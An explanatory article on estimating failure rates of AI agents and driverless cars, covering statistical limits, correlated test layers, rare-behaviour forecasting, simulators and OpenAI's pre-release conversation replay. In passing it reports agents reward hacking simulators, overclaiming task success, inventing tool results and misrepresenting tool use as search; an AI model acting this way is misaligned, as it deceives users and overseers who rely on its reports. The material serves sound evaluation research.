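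The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could give enough confidence that a program met one. They prescribed good development practice instead. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry never assumed that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. A cap on the refund agent's daily payments is one such mechanism.

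The refund agent is much easier to test than an aircraft, because the shop can run thousands of conversations in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. They also denied setting a numerical limit for all software, which some readers had assumed they had done. How much engineers can claim depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

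### 275 million miles

Driverless cars are harder to test than refund conversations because each mile takes time to drive and the worst failures kill people. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same method to them. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

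Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet. The same comparison for reported crashes, which are more frequent, would need 65 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) likewise suggested that accurate measurement might not be possible until a great many of the cars were on the road.

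Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026), reported more than 220 million fully autonomous miles by the end of March 2026. Waymo's figures for five areas add up to about 271 million by the end of June.

These miles strongly support a claim about serious injuries. Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is less than 8, so luck is not a plausible explanation if the human benchmark is right. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result doesn't extend to a mountain road in snow.

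These miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, and a single death would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles.

### Four assumptions behind the limit

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs the system receives in use, the system doesn't change, and the oracle detects every failure. Each of these conditions can fail for the refund agent.

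To get 30,000 conversations, the engineer might write 300 complaints and have a model reword each one 100 times. If the agent's failures depend almost entirely on the complaint rather than the wording, the engineer has only about 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, a hundred times higher than 30,000 independent trials would give. Running the birthday-present message 59 times measures only the agent's consistency on that message. The choice of complaints also matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, reliability always depends on the environment in which people use the product.

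The oracle may also miss failures. The grader in the earlier example flagged 18 of 20 wrong decisions, but the sample is so small that its true miss rate could be as high as 28%. At that rate, 30,000 conversations without a confirmed failure would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 7,200, provided the grader's misses are spread evenly. If it never recognises one kind of mistake, running more conversations won't reveal it. The same grader wrongly flagged 5% of correct decisions, so in 30,000 conversations clerks would have to check about 1,500 false alarms before anyone could say the run had no confirmed failures.

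The assumption of an unchanged system fails whenever engineers repair something. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of one command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

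Retraining a model breaks this assumption because it may change the model's decisions on any message, including the 30,000 that the old version handled correctly. The clean run is then evidence about a model the shop no longer uses. The engineer needs to run another 30,000 conversations, using new ones if the old ones influenced the training. Strictly speaking, the same is true when the supplier updates a hosted model without telling the shop.

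### Combining layers of tests

Most teams won't run 30,000 new conversations after every change, so they combine several weaker checks. If automatic tests and an AI grader each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults get past both.

If faults that escape one layer are more likely to escape the other, there is an extra term. The correlation between the misses, *ρ*, is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same faults. For two layers that each miss a share *m*, the share that escapes both is

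*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that escape both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Two layers of testing can tend to miss the same faults without influencing each other, because some faults are harder to find than others. If one fault in ten is hard, and each layer misses about 74% of the hard faults and 3% of the easy ones, each layer misses about 10% of all faults, and about 5.5% get past both. Littlewood and Strigini explain in the same way why supposedly independent versions of a program fail together. When one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

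In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two typical versions would have failed together on about one in two million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

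Testing can refute independence in this way but can't easily confirm it. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with a vote to settle disagreements. In a year of testing, engineers would probably see no two versions fail together, even if such joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours. If they assumed independence, they would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

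The refund shop has an easier task because it is not trying to prove such small rates. It could plant 200 faults and count how many escape both layers. About 2 should escape if the layers' misses are independent, and about 11 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, though, in which case the count would understate how many real faults escape.

An AI grader's errors are probably highly correlated with those of an agent that runs on a similar model, because the two models share much of their training text and their developers may have corrected them in similar ways. Suppose a customer writes, "Lovely, a kettle with a built-in leak." If the agent takes this for praise and closes the request, a grader with the same weakness will misread it too and approve the decision. A grader from another company may also misread the sarcasm, because the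 message is difficult for any model. Adding a different kind of check, such as comparing the payment ledger with the returns that reach the shop's warehouse, would probably reduce the overlap more than adding another model.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The 3/*n* rule uses only whether each conversation passed or failed. With a language model, engineers can also measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this measurement to predict failures in a large number of queries from a much smaller test.

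The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A message that produces a wrong refund in 1 run out of 200 has an elicitation probability of 0.5%, so it will usually pass a single test. Even if each of 10,000 messages has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The researchers measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test and keep the ten highest. They convert each of these probabilities into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the number of queries they would expect to need to find one that risky. Extreme value theory suggests that the points will often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries.

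On this scale, a straight line means that log *p* shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest of every 100 messages to the refund agent typically fails once in 1,000 runs, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 100. The logarithm (base 10) has gone from −3 to −2, so it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of messages | Failure probability of the riskiest message | Basis |
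|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 22 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 8 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Errors could still be large, with the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponding to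 a factor of about 50. A developer can therefore use such forecasts as a warning that a problem is likely, but not to certify a failure rate.

In most of these trials, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes a single pass through the model. Useful instructions can take many forms, so for a more realistic trial they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword. The method then predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. But sampling 100 answers to each of 900 queries takes 90,000 runs, and a developer could use those runs to test 90,000 different queries once each, without a forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by dropping low-risk queries early or by importance sampling, which concentrates runs on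 the most likely failures and corrects for the resulting bias.

The method also worked fairly well on behaviour that no one was trying to provoke. The researchers gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which the bad answer was, for example, to seek more power. On average, the forecast for the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it does with real tools.

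The experiments mostly extended these forecasts by a factor of no more than about 1,000. All the forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and that people don't adapt to the model. The refund shop can't count on the second assumption, because a customer who finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund can reuse it the next day and post it online.

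## Virtual environments

Engineers can use a virtual environment to test a self-driving car against dangers that are rare on real roads. They can simulate a child running out from between two parked vans ten thousand times in a night without putting anyone at risk. They can also test old and new versions of the software in exactly the same situation. How well the results carry over to a real street depends on the simulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the conditions that determine the car's behaviour there.

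### A simulated drive, step by step

Engineers testing driving software start by choosing scenarios, which they may take from recorded traffic, write by hand or find with a computer search. They then model the road and everyone else on it, run the software in the simulation and score the result. They also have to check the simulator against reality, because running more tests doesn't correct errors caused by an inaccurate simulator.

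*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test with all of these steps. The test covers 90 events, and each simulation starts 1.2 seconds before the event. A world model, a neural network that generates what happens next, produces the view from the front camera. The driving software plans a path from this view, and the simulated car follows it for about half a second. The world model then generates the view from the new position, and the software plans again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the car's decisions change what its camera shows next. The score depends on whether the car gets through the event.

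The researchers checked the simulator in two ways. They had the simulated car follow the path that a human driver had taken, and it completed all 90 events, so the simulation wasn't causing failures by itself. They also ran the driving software on real camera images and on the simulator's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decisions to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames. The remaining 1% could matter a lot if it consists mostly of difficult moments.

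Both checks concern the car's behaviour. Developers of world models often report how realistic the video looks instead, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions whether a better video score means a better simulator. A generated video can show trees perfectly but show the brake lights of the car in front half a second late.

### Recorded and reactive traffic

In log replay, the simplest kind of simulation, other road users repeat the movements they made in a recording. Their behaviour is realistic until the car under test departs from what the recorded car did. If the recorded car kept its speed with a van close behind and the new software brakes, the replayed van hits the car from behind, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide a danger, because a cyclist who swerved away from the recorded car will swerve again at the same moment, even if the new software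 gave no sign that it was about to turn. *Beyond the Benchmark* uses recorded paths for other road users, but its late start leaves the car little time to depart from the recording before the event.

In a reactive simulation, the other road users respond to the car, so the result depends on how well engineers have modelled them. If the simulated drivers are more patient than real ones, merging onto a motorway will look easier than it is.

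The camera view has to react as well. *HelloWorld* (2026) connects a world model to an open-source driving model. When the car leaves the recorded path, the world model generates the view along the new one. This adds a difficulty because the driving model now bases its decisions on generated images and the world model builds on its own earlier output, so both move steadily away from the recorded data.

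Carmakers already test their software in such generated worlds. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a system that feeds generated views from several cameras to the Chinese company's driving software during long scenarios that engineers can control. The paper scores how realistic the video is on a public set of driving scenes, which is weaker evidence of fidelity than a comparison of driving decisions.

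### Searching for crashes

American drivers crash about once in 500,000 miles, so a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic will mostly show uneventful driving. Engineers can instead search for dangerous situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues had a neural network control the eight cars nearest to the one under test and rewarded the network for every crash.

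Standard reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, failed because crashes were so rare that the network had almost nothing to learn from. After the researchers discarded the data from the 99.3% of steps with no immediate risk of a crash, the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars boxed in the test car.

A crash like this shows what can happen but not how often it would happen in real traffic. It may not even reveal a fault, since perhaps no driver could have avoided it.

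### Importance sampling

Engineers can get a realistic failure rate from unrealistically dangerous tests by importance sampling. They draw dangerous events more often than these occur in reality, then give each failure a weight, which is the true probability of the run divided by its probability in the test. For *n* runs,

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / *n*

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits 2% of these pedestrians. The true rate is 2 collisions per million trips, so engineers would need about 5 million ordinary trips to see ten of them. Instead they simulate 1,000 trips and put a pedestrian in half of them:

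| Type of trip | True share | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Nothing unusual happens | 0.9999 | 0.5 | About 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.002 by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 2 per million, whereas the unweighted count would give 1%.

The estimate is only as accurate as the real-world probabilities used to calculate it. If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the true collision rate is double the estimate. The method also works badly when the danger comes from events other than pedestrians stepping out. By the 3/*n* rule, the 500 ordinary trips without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.6% on such trips, and a single crash among them would have raised the overall estimate a thousandfold. An event that the test never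 samples adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on real roads.

Feng and colleagues used this method to get an estimate from their hostile traffic. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at every moment in it. If all the other cars behaved unnaturally all the time, the weights would vary enormously and the estimate would be useless. The researchers therefore let traffic follow natural driving patterns, except that selected cars made a dangerous move at selected moments. A neural network learned how likely that move should be.

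On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about 1 in 6 million runs in natural traffic and 1 in 310 runs in hostile traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic but only about 91,000 in hostile traffic. Hostile traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common but reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only about 2,100, because the unequal weights made the estimate noisier.

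Researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic. Estimates of the same precision took 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with more than 20 million runs in natural traffic on each.

These results agree with those from a simulation of natural traffic, which the researchers built from recordings of human driving and treated as representative of real roads. The simulation varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out weather, so its crash rate doesn't account for crashes on ice.

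### Simulation, track and road in the UN rules

A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted international rules for driverless cars on June 24, 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and the cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

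The three kinds of test have different weaknesses. A simulator can run a million near-collisions, but its model of wet brakes may be wrong. A track test uses real brakes but covers few situations. A road trial can reveal problems that nobody put in the simulator, but only as often as they occur on the road. The rules also require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria. A manufacturer could support the credibility of its simulator by performing the same emergency stop on the track and in the simulator and comparing the stopping distances.

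*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley on the UN's January draft, describes a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The UN chose this instead of setting a single number that a car must reach. That is sensible given how many miles a statistical demonstration would take. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after release and report on their performance.

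At the time of the vote, UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

### Simulated tools

The shop can test the refund agent by connecting it to copies of the shop's own software, like the practice database in an integration test. It can't copy a service that another company runs, such as a courier's tracking system, so it may use a language model to simulate that service. ToolEmu did this in 2023 to look for risky behaviour by agents. *PhGPO* (2026) describes a typical procedure. When the agent calls a tool, a language model receives the call, the tool's description, the user's request and the recent calls, then writes a short reply in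 the style of the real tool.

But tools often change stored data as well as reply. A payment tool, for example, also lowers the refundable amount, adds a line to the ledger and updates the order. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as simulated tools on 400 calls. The models received the stored data and the tool's own code, and had to predict both the reply and any changes to the data. They got the stored data right 99 to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. No model exceeded 4% on calls that made exactly five changes.

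The mistake often did not show in the reply. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models still gave an exactly correct reply in 50 to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. So the refund agent could read "refund issued" while the record still showed the full amount as refundable.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong field counted as a complete miss and some fields, such as timestamps, depended on a clock the models couldn't read. In the main results, the models also answered without extended reasoning. Even so, it seems safer to let ordinary code keep the stored data.

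In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each simulated tool as a program. They tested two versions against the real tools of Lark, an office application, on 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. A version based only on the documentation correctly predicted the success or failure of 58% of the calls and rejected 13 of the 25 valid ones. For the other version, the researchers first sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real tools and recorded the replies. This version predicted 94% of the outcomes correctly.

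With 3 errors in 50 calls, the true error rate could still be about 15%. The researchers also gave the simulator the same data the real tool held before each call, so the comparison doesn't test whether the simulated records would stay correct over a long conversation.

### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

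The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas people often asked for help with a return and waited for the agent's questions. When the model GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. People also accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulated customers more often changed their approach and offered other information.

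A simulator can also produce a realistic average when its results for particular groups of tasks are inaccurate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six success rates with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, which made the average 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the rates at the individual levels differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

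Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to luck, because the researchers classified each task from only five runs. Luck is a less likely explanation for the other gap, since 60% is not far from the agent's average on all the retail tasks. Neither figure is precise, because each level had only three tasks.

The gap between simulated and real results also varied with the customer's dialect. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, with whom the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it succeeded 39.4% of the time. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss that its agent serves some people much worse than others. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer.

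Automatic scoring is another source of error. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants gave a successful rating to 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and rated 33% of those it had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants can be wrong too. For example, a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

### Simulated computers and websites

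Engineers test agents that use a browser or a whole desktop on a virtual computer, which can be reset after every run. As long as the agent can't reach anything outside it, mistakes have no real-world effect. Engineers can also record everything that happens. *WebPageBench* (2026) uses mock websites that log each action, and scores a task by whether the required actions appear in the log. In its tests, agents claimed success far more often than the log confirmed it.

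The websites themselves are harder to reproduce. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) explains that saved copies of web pages are incomplete because real sites change in response to the visitor, and that full replicas take so much work that developers build only a few.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) tested models on simulated websites and on 70 tasks on real ones. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of the simulated tasks and 31.4% of the real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36.8% and 24.3%. The much weaker GPT-4o did slightly better on the real sites, with 5.7% against 3.4%. The three models ranked the same in both settings, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini on the real sites was only five tasks. The real tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so part of the drop may reflect their difficulty.

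Real websites are also an imperfect standard because they change between runs and many block automated visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failed task on a live site can mean either that the agent was incapable or that the site blocked it.

### Why simulations go wrong

A virtual environment can miss failures because engineers left out one of their causes. If the simulator for a shop's refund agent has no courier strikes, the agent never faces a hundred customers who all ask about the same missing van. More runs can't reveal the omission. Simulators are usually most realistic where engineers had the most data, and they have the least data on rare events.

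Another reason is that the simulator's small errors build up, as an agent's do over a long request. If a simulated payment tool updates its records correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of getting 20 updates in a row right. After a mistake, the agent acts on the wrong records, which leads to further states that no real customer would have produced. *HorizonDrive* (2026) describes the same problem in driving, where errors in the generated world compound with errors in the car's planned path.

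Training an agent in the simulator adds the risk of reward hacking, because the agent can raise its score as effectively by exploiting a fault in the simulator as by doing the job. If the simulated payment tool doesn't keep track of earlier refunds, the agent isn't penalised for refunding someone twice. If simulated customers accept every apology, the agent may learn to apologise instead of paying. The agent can do all this without recognising that it is in a simulation. *WebForge* (2026), a set of simulated websites, encrypts its stored data and includes deceptive codes to keep agents from finding shortcuts that real sites wouldn't offer.

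Roboticists have long dealt with imperfect simulators by randomising the features they are unsure about, such as lighting or friction, so that a system has to work across many versions of the world and can't rely on the peculiarities of one. Josh Tobin and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2017. Developers of agents use similar methods: *WebForge* adds pop-ups and network delays, and the tool simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) adds network failures and limits on how often an agent may call a tool. But engineers can randomise only what they have thought of. The resulting failure rate also doesn't directly indicate how often the system would fail in real use unless the random events occur at realistic frequencies or the engineers reweight the results.

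The alternative is to calibrate the simulator on real data. *ParaAgent* trained its tool simulator on 241,949 real requests and responses. With recorded calls, the simulated office tools reached 94% rather than 58%. Simulated people are harder to calibrate. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write new instructions for one simulated customer and tried them on 50 tasks. Some features of its behaviour moved closer to those of real people, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the average gap in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. The trial was small and better methods may exist, but correcting one visible difference can make others worse.

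A simulator that fits its calibration data may still be wrong elsewhere, so engineers need separate data to check it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a wide range of tasks, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The refund shop could also compare its simulated customers with recorded conversations that it didn't use to build them.

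## Replaying real conversations before release

The shop could use recorded conversations to check its simulated customers, or to replace them. An engineer cuts each conversation off just after a customer's message and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such replays predict a model's behaviour after release. The researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because it used private conversations. But the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and report several results that count against the method.

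### The five steps

Suppose the shop wants to replace the refund agent's model. The engineer draws 50,000 customer messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, the engineer keeps only the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix). The draw has to be random because if the engineer picked out the angriest customers, the share of bad replies would no longer estimate the share in ordinary use.

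The new model then writes one reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to the live service. The replay stops there because the real customer's next message was a response to the original reply, not the new one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list of known problems. The engineer adds any important ones, writes fixed grading instructions for each problem on the list and counts the replies that the grader flags. If 20 of the 50,000 replies promise a refund that the agent never makes, the forecast is 40 per 100,000. The team then freezes the forecasts and can use them to decide whether to release the model.

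After the release, the same graders read a sample of the new model's real conversations. The team checks whether the audit overlooked any kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close each forecast came. Using the same grader twice makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all rude replies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the measured rate.

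### Data and rival forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period in which OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The study covers the "Thinking" versions of these models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and some other categories, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

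An AI grader checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with a violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The replay was compared with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", a collection of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. This test covers nine of the content categories. The second was a forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

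For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release decision. All forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

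### Predicting which rates rise

In the nine categories where both methods yielded predictions, those from the replay had the right direction for 92% of the changes in rate of at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, compared with 54% for those from the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, the replay predictions had the right direction for 84% of changes that large.

The 92% and 54% figures are based on only 13 changes, of which the replay predicted 12 correctly and the prompts 7. In five cases the replay was right and the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five involved extremist content. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change, but in real use the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. A fixed set of hard prompts can't show a change between models that all pass every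 one. If small changes are also counted, the gap narrows to 20 correct out of 27 for the replay and 16 for the prompts.

### Predicting the rates themselves

The researchers also compared the forecast rates with the real ones across 20 categories and three new models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others would also get a high correlation.

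The forecast of no change is therefore the harder test, and overall the replay didn't beat it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast of no change (rate for GPT-5.2) | Forecast from the replay | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
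| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold, and predicted that it would fall when it tripled. But the replay predicted the large rise in false claims about tools almost exactly.

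In the registered test, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies show the misbehaviour, then

score = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better. The score gives more weight to common problems, so the 2.5-fold error on untrue facts cost the replay more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. Its gain on false claims about tools roughly cancelled its loss on untrue facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remained.

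Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. In those categories, GPT-5.2's rate already predicts GPT-5.4's well, while the replay adds errors of its own. The replay's prediction was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This explanation is reasonable, but before the release a team would have to rely on the replay itself to find out which categories will change.

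The replay scored better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the statistical support is modest. The difference was not significant for the forecasts registered in March (*p* = 0.13). It was significant for the April forecasts and remained so, narrowly (*p* = 0.047), after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the prompts look worse. Because they found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the result as confirmation.

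### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay's environment differs from the live service, or because people's conversations have changed since the engineer collected the prefixes. The researchers separated the two by running an extra replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own period of use. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

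forecast / actual = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual)

Both rates in the left-hand bracket come from the same model in the same replay environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. In the right-hand bracket, the conversations come from the same period, so a difference points to the environment. If old conversation prefixes double a rate and the replay environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

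For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the live service, which they have since corrected.

The refund shop could easily make a mistake of this kind. Suppose the engineer replays last Tuesday's conversation about the cracked kettle, but the agent looks up the order as it stands today. The new model refuses the refund because the record now includes the one the old model paid, and the forecast wrongly shows a sharp rise in refusals. To prevent this, the engineer has to restore the order as it was when the customer wrote.

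The age of the prefixes also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now suspect that the most recent ones would have worked better. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

Before a release, a developer can measure the environment's error by having the current model replay its own past conversations and comparing the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models it released in July, gives a median error of 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI then compared a replay by the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay by GPT-5.5. If the environment halves a rate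 for both models, the comparison still gives the right relative change.

In this forecast, disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged the rate low enough to release the model. It had set a loose significance threshold, which allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, chance alone could produce about two false alarms.

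The last of the method's five steps is to compare the forecasts with real use. OpenAI could not do this fairly for its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because its improvements had changed the replay too much in the meantime. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old version of the replay running until the comparison is done.

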